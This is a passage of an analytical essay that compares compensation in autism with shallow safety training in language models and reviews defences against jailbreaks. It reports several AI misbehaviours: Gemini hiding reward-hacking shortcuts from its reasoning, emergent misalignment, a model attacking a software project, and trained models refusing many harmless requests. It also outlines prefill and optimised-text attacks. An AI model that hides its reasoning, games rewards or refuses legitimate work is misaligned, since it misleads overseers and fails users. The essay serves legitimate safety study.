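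The evidence on speed is thin and inconsistent. Participants in the 2019 survey by Livingston and colleagues said their strategies could be too slow for fast-moving conversation. One man who identified as autistic thought he could get social situations right "if I could choose offline with more time to reflect and from afar". But in the 2024 eye-tracking study by Wu and colleagues, autistic adults took about two seconds longer per story than non-autistic adults, which was not a significant difference.

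Brain-imaging studies have not found slower answers either. *Specific Brain Activity During Theory of Mind Tasks in Autistic Individuals* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 of them. At least nine compared response times, and none of those nine found a difference between autistic and non-autistic participants. But the nine studies had only 12 to 22 people in each group, and in some, participants answered after an animation ended, when they might already have worked out the answer. In four of the nine, autistic participants made more errors, so they were not matching the other group's accuracy by taking longer.

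*Self-Regulation of the Fusiform Face Area in Autism Spectrum* reports a result closer to the prediction. Autistic and non-autistic participants were equally accurate on tests of face processing. Non-autistic participants were faster at remembering faces than cars, but autistic participants were not. The paper interprets this as a sign that compensation takes extra time. It could also mean that the autistic participants had less practice with faces. Recognising a face is also a different skill from working out what someone thinks.

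### Brain activity behind good performance

*Autistic adolescents show atypical activation of the brain's mentalizing system* (White, Frith and colleagues, 2014) is the study most often cited as evidence of an unusual route. It followed two groups of autistic children for five years from primary-school age, one that had passed classic theory-of-mind tests and one that had failed them. In adolescence, both groups took harder tests and were scanned during a story-based theory-of-mind task. The group that had failed as children had improved but still did worse than non-autistic adolescents.

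Both autistic groups showed very similar, heightened activity in the brain areas people normally use to think about mental states. White and colleagues found no differences elsewhere in the brain. The adolescents who had always passed therefore seemed to be using the usual areas with more effort, one of the patterns Livingston and Happé expect in deep compensation.

But the group that still had difficulty showed the same extra activity, so the activity alone cannot explain why the other group succeeded. It may be a general feature of autism that has little to do with how well someone understands others. The successful group also had no known history of failing such tests, so they may have had no difficulty in theory of mind to compensate for.

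Other studies have found no extra activity. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (Dufour, Redcay and colleagues, 2013) compared 31 autistic adults with 462 non-autistic adults as they read stories about beliefs. The Transmitter's *social brain activity may not differ in some autistic people* describes a later study in which autistic and non-autistic participants had similar scores and brain activity. Uta Frith, one of the researchers on the adolescent study, cautioned that a single task may not be enough to reveal a difference.

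The 2026 meta-analysis found differences in autistic participants' theory-of-mind network. The thalamus and precuneus featured consistently, while the temporoparietal junction, an area involved in thinking about beliefs, was less involved than in non-autistic participants. However, the method infers networks by combining the reported locations of activity with a map of connections in healthy people's brains, and autistic people's connections may differ from that map. The analysis also did not select people who performed well, so it shows how autistic people differ on average rather than how some of them succeed.

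Jasmin, Martin and Gotts (2023), in *Atypical connectivity aids conversation in autism*, came closest to a direct test. They scanned 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic males during six-minute conversations with an experimenter, mostly about the participants' own interests. They trained a program to tell the groups apart using 81 features of their language, and it classified 74% of the participants correctly. They used its score for each person to measure how typical that person's language was.

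If unusual brain activity helps people compensate, it should be most pronounced in those with the most typical language. Jasmin and colleagues found this pattern in the right inferior frontal gyrus, an area that is also unusually active in many compensated dyslexic readers. Autistic participants with more typical language had stronger connections between this area and the rest of the brain (r = 0.56). Non-autistic participants showed no such correlation (r = −0.18), and the difference between the groups was significant.

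This is good evidence of compensation, but not necessarily of deep compensation. The study did not test theory of mind, so the participants might have had good conversations without understanding the experimenter's thoughts any better. Those with more typical language also showed fewer signs of autism on the ADOS, so they may have had milder difficulties to begin with. The study found the link in a sample of 19 people, and in only one of the three brain areas tested.

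No study appears to have measured accuracy, speed, brain activity and success in new situations in the same autistic people. No one has compared deep and shallow compensators under strain either, so Prediction 6 remains a hypothesis for people.

### Training a model to turn back

The most direct remedy for shallow safety training is to show the model how to recover after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built examples in which a harmful answer breaks off, sometimes in the middle of a step, and a refusal follows. Ordinary training data contains very few examples like these.

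The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests of this kind, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model learned to minimise

0.2 × average of −ln P(refusal | request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) + 0.8 × average of −ln P(original reply | ordinary instruction)

where k was 0 half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The first part makes a refusal likely even after a harmful opening. The second keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to what they were.

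The table shows how often the model produced harmful output before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

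The deeper safety training slightly lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training.

The supplied openings are the easiest test here, because the model had practised on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way can still fail after much longer openings. The model was also worse at resisting the other attacks, which were less like its training. On the same set of requests, harmful output fell by more than 90% with 40 supplied tokens but only by about half with optimised text.

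Recovery training therefore taught the model more than a response to one kind of opening, though what it learned was still tied to the training situation. It also made refusals last longer under harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them. In clinical terms, the model may have learned a broader rule, such as refusing whenever the preceding text looks dangerous, without better understanding what a request would lead to.

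### Putting the training in order

A model might also learn safety more thoroughly if it trains on easy examples before hard ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They started with versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 whose refusals had already been removed, so any safety the models showed came from the new training.

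To rank the pairs, they asked each untrained model the question and compared its answer with the two replies:

margin = similarity to the safe reply − similarity to the unsafe reply

A pair with a high margin is easy because the model's answer is already close to the safe reply. The researchers sorted the pairs from easy to hard and divided them into three stages. Within each stage, they trained the model on the easiest pairs first and gradually added the rest.

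They also changed the reference model at the start of each stage. In this kind of training, the loss for a pair is −ln σ(βz), where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and z measures how much better the model separates the two replies than a reference copy does. The gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(βz). With β at 0.1, as in the study, this factor is 0.5 when z is 0 but only about 0.007 when z is 50, so the model learns almost nothing from a pair it already separates well. Making the current model the new reference resets z to 0, and learning speeds up again.

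Models trained on the same pairs in random order, with a fixed reference, gave harmful replies to an average of 23.5% of requests from three outside benchmarks. The staged method reduced this to 9.9%. Updating the reference at each stage but keeping the order random within stages lowered the rate by about 4.5 percentage points, while gradual ordering with a fixed reference lowered it by 9.7 points. The order of the examples therefore seems to matter more than updating the reference.

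Kumar and colleagues also measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position:

suppression = ln P(token, before training) − ln P(token, after training)

Over positions 20 to 100, mean suppression rose from 3.3 with ordinary training to 9.0 with the staged method. These values are natural logarithms, so ordinary training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than before training, while the staged method made it about 8,000 times less likely.

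The staged method was deeper in that it had more effect late in a reply, but it also had more effect everywhere else. Suppression over the whole reply roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7-fold, so the later tokens did not receive a larger share of the change. The figures also come from unsafe replies similar to those in the training pairs, which the training is designed to make unlikely. They don't measure how often the model would switch to a refusal.

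The models' behaviour is better evidence of depth. After deeper safety training, the success rate of attacks that supplied a harmful opening fell from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3, from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama 3 and from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi-1.5. The rate of harmful replies also fell more for kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training examples (from 29.7% to 7.5%) than for the common kinds (from 16.5% to 4.4%).

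The deeper training had little downside. The models still refused almost no harmless requests on XSTest, and their scores on two general benchmarks changed by about three points at most. They do not need extra time to answer, because all the added work happens before or during training. However, a supplied opening still worked on Llama 3 more than a quarter of the time.

### Deciding before replying

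A model that reasons about a request before answering is the closest counterpart to a person who works out what someone else is thinking. In *ShallowDefend*, the model first writes an assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, and finally a reply.

The training used conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages, and an equal number of harmless conversations. A simple rule scored the model 1 if its final decision was right and it had also written a reply, and 0 otherwise. In a second version, another model judged the reply itself. The table gives results for the simple rule.

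| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen3 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, AdvBench requests spread over several messages | 54.5% | 98.8% | 49.2% | 97.1% |
| Safe replies, conversations by human attackers | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Safe replies, average of five sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
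| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

The models became much safer, including against attacks not used in the training. Without the further training, asking Llama for an assessment raised its average only from 59.9% to 66.3%, so most of the gain came from the training. Human attackers still defeated the trained Llama in about four out of ten conversations.

Both models also refused many more harmless requests. They seem to have become more cautious in general, or to have relied more on how a request looked. Learning to work out the consequences of a request should have made them better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The method also slows every reply, because the model has to write the assessment first.

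The decision controls the reply. When the researchers forced the model to write "refuse", a safe reply followed every time, even before training. But the rule checked only the decision, so the training didn't require the model to base that decision on its assessment. A model could get a full score by spotting suspicious wording and then writing an assessment to match.

### Training that changes only the reasoning

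Trying to solve this problem by directly rewarding or penalising the assessment can make the written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

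For example, suppose a shortcut scores 1 point, doing the task properly scores an average of 0.6, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5. A shortcut then scores 0.5 if the model mentions it, which is less than doing the task properly, but still scores 1 if the model doesn't. Training that raises the probability of whatever scores best will therefore favour shortcuts that the model doesn't mention, even though the penalty was meant to discourage all shortcuts.

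Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Similarly, when social skills training rewards an autistic child for hiding signs of confusion, the child looks less confused, but adults learn less about what the child has understood. The Gemini result came from an accident in a single run and concerned shortcuts, not refusals, but Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

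Reasoning before a reply therefore counts as the model's equivalent of deep compensation only if it affects what the model does. In *ShallowDefend*, forcing the model to write "refuse" showed that the decision has this effect, but not that the assessment does.

### Safety labels from the start

Deeper training can also begin before the model learns to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues' models regularly label their own text as safe or unsafe. They argue that removing harmful documents from pretraining is not enough, because a model can derive harmful answers from harmless facts.

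They demonstrated this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. A model may learn that drug B causes heart failure, which is useful to a patient but also answers the question of which drug would cause heart failure in another person. After the researchers removed every direct answer to such questions from the pretraining data, the model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when they supplied the opening of its reply. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on safe questions to 53.9%, compared with 73.5% when only the direct answers were removed.

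Li and colleagues instead inserted a short safety label, chosen by a small classifier, after each passage of the pretraining text. In their experiments with real text, they ended the document after any passage labelled unsafe. The model so learned to check its own writing at regular intervals and stop when it turned harmful. In the invented world, the rate of harmful answers after a supplied opening fell to 7.6%, and the model answered 75.0% of safe questions correctly.

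The researchers then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and compared it with a model that learned to write the labels only after pretraining. Learning the labels earlier raised the share of unsafe replies the model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%. It also made the model slightly more likely to flag safe replies, so the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%.

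This method checks the whole reply, whereas *ShallowDefend* decides at the start. It requires labelling the pretraining text and generating extra tokens in every reply. Its main weakness is that it depends on the model continuing to produce the labels, and harmful fine-tuning can still undo most of the protection if the provider takes no precautions.

### Whether deeper training holds up better

The evidence from models supports the main part of Prediction 6. Each method made models safer against at least some attacks unlike the training, though none made them reliable everywhere. The study by Kumar and colleagues is the strongest evidence because its two training methods used the same examples and, in most cases, the same number of steps. In the recovery experiment, Llama-2 received extra safety training that the original model lacked, so some of its improvement might have come from the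 additional examples rather than from where the refusals appeared.

Whether deeper safety training slows a model depends on the method. Recovery training and staged training don't slow a model's answers, but assessments and safety labels do. Response speed is therefore a poor sign of how deep a model's safety training is.

The results also show that depth in tokens differs from depth in the clinical sense. Recovery training changes a model's behaviour far into a reply but may add only a broader rule. *ShallowDefend* has most of its effect near the beginning of a reply, yet its method looks more like working out what another person intends. There is no convincing evidence that either gives the model the flexible understanding that defines deep compensation, and the extra refusals in *ShallowDefend* are a reason to doubt that it does.

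### Whether general ability helps

Testing Prediction 5 requires giving the same safety training to models of different ability. Kumar and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With ordinary training, larger models were less safe. The staged method kept the rate of harmful replies between 2% and 8% at every size, and its advantage over ordinary training grew from 1.6 percentage points in the smallest model to 13 in the middle one and 29 in the largest.

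This result contradicts the prediction that more capable models will behave better on ordinary safety tests, possibly because a larger model gives more useful answers to harmful requests, while a small one may appear safe only because it fails to answer properly. The comparison covers one model family, with one training run at each size, so it can't establish a general rule. But it shows that greater ability doesn't always make ordinary safety training more effective.

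Greater ability may still help a model recognise harm. Li and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Among those that learned safety labels only after pretraining, the larger models were much better at classifying replies. A larger model that has learned to judge replies can therefore be better at it without being less likely to write a harmful one. Ji and colleagues also found that larger models initially lost their safe behaviour faster under harmful fine-tuning.

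IQ and executive function play a different role in autism than general ability does in a language model. Livingston and Happé describe higher childhood IQ as one of the strongest predictors of good outcomes in adulthood, and they cite a study in which executive function predicted everyday living skills better than IQ did. These abilities could help someone remember social rules, plan a conversation or hold back an unwanted response. The person is then using general ability for the social behaviour they are trying to produce, whereas a model's general ability is just as useful for writing a harmful answer as for writing a good refusal.

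In an imaging study that Livingston and Happé cite, unaffected siblings of autistic adolescents had more typical brain activity during social exclusion if the siblings had higher IQs. A higher IQ might therefore help some people develop more typical social processing, instead of only helping them improve their behaviour by working around a difficulty.

Prediction 5 has moderate support in autism, mainly for executive function, but its first part failed in the best comparison of models. Its second part, that the tendency to continue harmful text is just as strong in more capable models, is largely untested. To test it, researchers would have to compare aligned and base models of several sizes after the same harmful openings. For now, a model's training predicts its safety better than its capability does.

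## Where the comparison breaks down

A model with shallow safety training still tends to continue harmful text, while an autistic person who compensates still has trouble working out what others think or feel. Research on empathy, morality and social motivation gives no good reason to think that autistic people's learned manners cover a hidden indifference to others.

### Reading minds and caring about people

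Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy and Autism*, gave a questionnaire on both to 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic people. The autistic participants reported less of both on average, but their scores also varied more, so the average describes many of them poorly.

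There are conflicting findings on affective empathy in autism. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* reports less of it in 34 autistic people than in 33 others, whereas Brett and colleagues cite a study in which autistic people shared negative emotions more strongly than others did. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* suggests that findings conflict partly because some researchers combine compassion for someone who is suffering with the observer's own discomfort, while others measure only one of them. Sharing a mood also differs from caring, since a nurse can look after a frightened patient without becoming frightened.

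What people give up for others is more direct evidence. Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, asked 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults to divide money between themselves and other people. The researchers paid out some of the choices, so generosity could have a real cost. They converted each person's choices into an angle:

angle = arctan [(average given − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

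A larger angle means more generosity, and someone who keeps 83 on average and gives 73 has an angle of about 35°. Both groups were about equally generous to the person closest to them (39.6° for autistic adults and 40.5° for non-autistic adults). Towards someone they had met but whose name they had forgotten, autistic adults averaged 20.4° and non-autistic adults 7.8°. Towards a complete stranger, the averages were 15.3° and 6.0°, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

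Earlier studies in Japan and Germany also found autistic adults more generous to people they were not close to. But one study of autistic adolescents and young adults found them less generous to people they were close to, and *Reduced social preferences in autism* reports that autistic participants gave unusually little to charities that help people. The evidence is too mixed to show that autistic people are kinder than others, but it doesn't fit the idea that they generally lack concern for others.

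Studies of moral judgment also support this. In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* (Patil, Melsbach and colleagues, 2016), autistic and non-autistic adults judged dilemmas about harming one person to help others similarly, because two tendencies cancelled out. Autistic traits were associated with less willingness to cause the harm, while alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that many non-autistic people also have, was associated with more willingness and less concern for the victim. In *Right temporoparietal junction underlies avoidance of moral transgression in autism spectrum disorder* (2021), a mathematical model of participants' choices suggested that autistic participants followed a rule against serving a bad cause because they judged the consequences of their actions more severely. If so, they followed the rule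 out of moral concern.

*An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* reports that autistic people were less likely to use moral disengagement, the excuses people make to justify wrongdoing. Claude Mythos 5 used invalid arguments to conclude that its target was simulated, and these look more like moral disengagement than like anything in research on compensation. However, judgments may not match conduct, which *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* acknowledges as a limitation of its own studies.

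### Whether compensators want social contact

Some psychologists have explained autism by reduced social motivation. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*, Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé (2012) asked children to rate pictures, then an experimenter said she had drawn one of them. Non-autistic children raised their ratings in front of her, but autistic children did not. Chevallier and colleagues attributed this to reduced interest in pleasing people. However, the autistic children might not have realised that praise would please her, or might have preferred to be honest. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, some autistic children protected their reputation when it was explicitly at risk.

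Happé later argued the opposite with Livingston and Shah in *Compensation in Autism is Not Consistent with Social Motivation Theory* (2019), a response to Jaswal and Akhtar's *Being vs appearing socially uninterested* (2019), which had challenged the assumption that autistic people lack social interest. Livingston and colleagues argued that people who did not value social contact would be unlikely to work so hard at it, so compensators must have intact social motivation. They speculated that it might even be higher than usual, because compensating takes so much energy. They also suggested that low motivation may protect people from that drain on their energy, and warned against assuming that clinicians should try to raise it.

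The argument that social motivation is intact is convincing for people who say they compensate to make friends. It is weaker for those who compensate to keep a job or avoid bullying, because they may care a lot about how others treat them without wanting more company. There is little direct evidence for the suggestion that social motivation is heightened.

The comparison can still hold if it concerns only how a behaviour relates to its source. But motivation is also a real difference between the cases. People who want a conversation to go well can notice that a rule has failed and look for a better one. A deployed model's weights don't change until a developer trains it again, so it has no equivalent way to improve from one conversation to the next.

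### Misunderstanding in both directions

The clinical account of compensation depends on autistic people having a difficulty to work around. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, has argued that much of this apparent difficulty is a "double empathy problem", a mutual failure of understanding between people with different dispositions. According to *The social self*, autistic people in one experiment passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic people did, while mixed pairs did worse.

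Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) gave 36 groups, with 143 adults in total, five minutes to build a tower (*Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*). All-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did. Autistic participants reported less rapport when they worked with non-autistic people.

The signals linked to rapport also differ. *Communication in Autistic Adults* describes research in which non-autistic pairs had more rapport when they used more eye contact and small signs of listening, such as nodding, while autistic pairs had more rapport when they used these signals less. An autistic woman who has taught herself to make eye contact might therefore get on better with a non-autistic colleague and worse with an autistic one. Under Prediction 1, a failure in a new setting counts as evidence that her rule is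 inflexible, but here the other person's expectations have changed as well.

A defender of the clinical account can accept most of this. Autistic people mostly live among non-autistic people, and many find them hard to read, whatever the reason. Mutual misunderstanding could still produce the effort and the learned rules that Livingston and Happé describe. But the cause would then lie partly in the relationship between two people, whereas misunderstanding between Llama-2 and its users does not cause the model's shallow refusals.

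### Doubts about the tests

*Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) challenges the evidence that autistic people have difficulty inferring what others think. Deaf children, blind children and children with language impairments also tend to fail false-belief tasks, and many autistic people pass them. The tasks depend heavily on language. In one set of studies, vocabulary accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation in scores.

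Some early findings also shrank when other researchers repeated them. On the Strange Stories task, in which people explain why characters said what they did, the original studies found a difference of 1.70 standard deviations between autistic and non-autistic participants. Later replications averaged 0.23. Gernsbacher and Yergeau stress that the interval around this figure includes zero, but they use an unusually strict 99.9% interval (−0.48 to 0.02). The usual 95% interval, about −0.38 to −0.08, would exclude zero. The replications therefore suggest a small average difference, with the two groups' scores overlapping by roughly 90%.

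A more serious problem for research on compensation is that scores on different tests of theory of mind are barely correlated. Scores on Strange Stories and on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes had an average correlation of 0.09. Scores on the animated triangles test, which Livingston and colleagues used in their 2018 study of adolescents, did not correlate significantly with Strange Stories scores either. If the triangles test measures theory of mind poorly, some adolescents in the "high compensation" group may have had no difficulty to compensate for.

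The sizes of the groups in that study add to the doubt. Of the 136 adolescents, 82 did poorly with the triangles and 76 had good social behaviour. If the two measures were unrelated, one would expect

82 × 76 / 136 ≈ 46

adolescents to combine poor theory of mind with good social behaviour. The study found 42, and the difference is well within chance. Some of them may still have been compensating, as their better executive function suggests, but the mere existence of the group is not evidence of it.

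Gernsbacher and Yergeau also object that when autistic people pass a test, researchers often suppose that they "hack out" the answer by some other route, and then devise a harder test. This makes the original claim almost impossible to refute. The same mistake is possible with Prediction 4 because it requires a sensitive test, and a researcher can dismiss any test that finds no difficulty as not sensitive enough. The best defence is to choose the test in advance and accept the result.

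*Judging meaning* reports that autistic adults did only slightly worse than others on most tests of communication, including one with animated shapes, yet had substantial difficulties in everyday life. Compensation doesn't explain this gap, which may exist because laboratory tests miss much of what makes real conversation hard.

### A difficulty that may not be about minds

Livingston and Happé assume that compensators use general abilities where other people use specialised social ones. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, doubts that the original difficulty is specific to social understanding. The evidence includes an experiment that replaced a person's false belief with a false sign. A signpost turned towards the box that held an object, and then the two boxes swapped places, so the sign pointed to the wrong box. Autistic children with a verbal age of 4 to 10 failed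 both this task and an equivalent false-belief task, as did typically developing children aged 3 to 5. Typically developing children aged 5 to 7 usually passed both.

The autistic children did well on separate tests of working memory and of holding back an obvious response, so weaknesses in those abilities probably don't explain the result. Leekam concludes that the children had trouble with misleading representations in general, whether beliefs or signs. If that is right, autistic people who reason out what someone believes may not be substituting a general ability for a specialised social one, because non-autistic people may also use general abilities for this.

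That would undermine Livingston and Happé's explanation of why compensating is tiring, but not their definition, which requires only that behaviour improves while a difficulty persists. A general difficulty with representations can persist too.

### Managing impressions under stigma

Another challenge is that the ways autistic people adjust their behaviour are not specific to autism. Khudiakova, Alexandrovsky and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know and Do Not Know About Camouflaging*, treat camouflaging as a form of impression management, the ordinary effort to control how others see us. They compare the three parts of the most widely used camouflaging questionnaire to things other people do: compensation to preparing for a job interview or a date, masking to hiding a stigmatised identity, and assimilation to an immigrant's attempts to fit in. In the general population, people who score high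 on this questionnaire also tend to score high on one about self-presentation.

Khudiakova and colleagues do not claim that the experience is the same for everyone. Members of a dominant group may manage impressions to get ahead, whereas autistic people often do it to avoid harm. Greig, Coundouris and Henry (2026), in *Autistic Traits and Camouflaging*, describe the motive as "social survival". In a meta-analysis of 50 studies with 16,895 participants, they found that people with more autistic traits camouflage more.

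The link between autistic traits and camouflaging was weaker among people with an autism diagnosis than in the general population. A group of diagnosed people varies less in autistic traits, which would weaken the correlation even if camouflaging were a response to autistic difficulties in both groups. Autistic traits were most strongly linked to assimilation, a part of the questionnaire that includes the feeling of performing in social situations and may partly measure social anxiety.

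The same person can use both impression management and compensation, but the two imply different things about apparent failures. Someone managing impressions will adjust to the audience and the stakes, and may stop among trusted friends. An observer could mistake this for a failure under Prediction 1. Researchers can tell choice from failure only by asking people what they were trying to do, and few studies of behaviour in new settings have done so.

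### Attackers, resets and expressions of distress

Model safety research differs from clinical research in how it looks for failures. Attackers, and researchers imitating them, search for inputs that defeat a refusal. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

so a model that refuses 99% of the time will almost certainly fail against someone persistent. No one tests autistic people's social skills this way. A worst case from a search for attacks is therefore not comparable with an average from a clinical study, even if both are percentages of failures.

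Repetition also affects people and models differently. A person remembers the last attempt and may grow wary or tired, while a model normally starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore put a model in exactly the same situation hundreds of times. They can also change its weights directly, as in fine-tuning, which has no equivalent in the clinical account.

Some model failures are still relevant despite these differences. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project with no adversary involved, and models made unsafe tool calls in response to plainly worded requests. Researchers can also run better experiments on models, because resets and access to the weights let them change one thing at a time.

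The strain of compensating is harder to match in models. Autistic adults describe exhaustion and anxiety, which matter whether or not they affect behaviour. Models do sometimes write as if distressed. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content. It also notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if panicking while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. This looks a little like Prediction 3.

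Marks and colleagues think the likely cause is that the model predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would express. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers some support, because probes for emotional content worked as well on base models as on models with further training, so the representations come from pretraining. Neither this explanation nor the probe result shows that a model feels anything or that refusing tires it.

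### What shortcut learning already predicts

Machine learning has its own explanation for much of this, called shortcut learning. For example, an image classifier may learn to identify cows by the grass around them. This shortcut fails under a distribution shift, which is a change in the kind of input the model receives, such as photographs of cows on a beach.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose a model refuses 99% of bluntly worded dangerous requests but only 20% of those in unusual wording. If 98% of the requests in its safety test are blunt, its refusal rate is

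0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 97%

If attackers then use unusual wording half the time, the rate falls to about 60%, even though the model hasn't changed. This calculation doesn't involve a persisting tendency or a person who compensates.

Prediction 1 therefore adds nothing to what shortcut learning already predicts. Shortcut learning also explains much of the evidence for Prediction 3, because a very long conversation is an unfamiliar input too. A test of strain would have to use long conversations of a kind the model had been trained on. Shortcut learning also predicts the main part of Prediction 6, since training that makes a shortcut less useful should generalise better.

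Prediction 2 goes slightly beyond shortcut learning, which doesn't by itself imply that a model will judge a request correctly when asked and still carry it out. Shortcut learning is consistent with this behaviour, though, because a question about harm and a long task are different kinds of input, and training may have covered one better than the other. The part of Prediction 5 about general ability improving the behaviour also goes beyond shortcut learning, but it failed in the best available comparison of models.

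Prediction 4 adds the most to shortcut learning, which implies that a refusal will fail on some inputs but not what the model will do instead. The model might produce nonsense, change the subject or give a harmless answer. Prediction 4 implies that it will do what its base model would have done. This is a specific claim about next-token probabilities, and it was largely correct for the later parts of harmful answers in Llama-2.

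Young's mathematical argument also implies, without relying on the clinical account, that later tokens should stay close to the base model. It explains why in terms of the training signal and specifies where the change should stop. The comparison with autism could have led someone to look for the effect, but it doesn't explain how training produces it.

### A character instead of a rule

According to the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply, so training on a narrow behaviour can change many traits at once. The comparison with compensation implies instead that safety training adds a narrow behaviour and leaves the model's other traits unchanged.

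Their main example is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write code with security holes that nobody had asked for, and it began to express a wish to harm humans. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad change did not occur, although the code was the same. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that at first the model gives 99% probability to a careful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. A careful character would insert an unrequested flaw 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability of a malicious Assistant is

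(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

and after two it is about 96%. If the user asks for the flaw and both characters would comply equally often, the example is no evidence either way and the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues consider the idea that fine-tuning works exactly like this too strong, but it conveys the general logic.

Other experiments also suggest that characters affect how a model behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on stories, its assistant adopted the habits of the characters who most resembled an assistant. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* reports that pushing a model's internal activity towards its Assistant character significantly reduced harmful replies to 1,100 jailbreak attempts in 44 categories of harm. But those attempts worked by asking the model to play someone else, so they were the kind this method was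 most likely to prevent.

The most relevant evidence for Prediction 4 comes from text outside the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for help with a harmless probability problem or with poisoning a city's water. Claude continued with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across 50 variations of this test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Claude also changed the subject whenever it was given the start of instructions for making a biological weapon, even without chat formatting. Safety training evidently changed more in this model than how it begins its replies.

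Both accounts can explain why a supplied opening works on other models. Under the persona selection model, a reply that begins helpfully is evidence that the Assistant is complying, so the model continues to comply. The accounts differ over what should happen next. If the opening has changed the character, the model should also behave worse on unrelated questions later in the conversation, whereas if it has only bypassed a shallow refusal, the model should refuse the next dangerous request as usual. Zhang and colleagues found that most well-aligned models refused again as soon as a marker opened a new assistant turn. This favours the shallow-refusal explanation, although the marker might also bring back the Assistant character.

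The persona selection model shares a weakness with deep compensation: both can explain away results that don't fit. Marks and colleagues attribute attacks that use strings of nonsense to "bugs" that distort the model's portrayal of the Assistant. They may be right, but if any unhumanlike failure can be called a bug, the theory risks ruling nothing out. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and expect that much more later training could make it a worse guide. The LessWrong post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves even now.

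### Comparing autistic people with machines

Autistic people have good reason to be wary of comparisons with machines. Gernsbacher and Yergeau criticise published work that grouped autistic people with robots and chimpanzees as the only ones without a theory of mind. They also quote a psychologist who imagined that autistic people see others as noisy bags of skin. They argue that such claims do practical harm, because people who believe that autistic people don't understand even their own minds may discount what autistic people say about themselves. Psychologists have argued in American courts that autistic people lack a theory of mind.

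Comparing two processes does not imply that autistic people resemble machines, just as comparing the heart to a pump does not imply that people in general do. But readers may remember the comparison and forget its limits. An employer who had heard that learned behaviour is "shallow" might start to distrust an autistic employee's honesty, though the research on morality gives no grounds for that distrust.

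Using autism only where no other example works as well would reduce the risk. Compensated dyslexia illustrates Prediction 4 at least as well, and few people would take slow reading as a sign of bad character. Prediction 2 is harder to separate from autism, because the contrast between explicit and spontaneous tasks comes from research on theory of mind.
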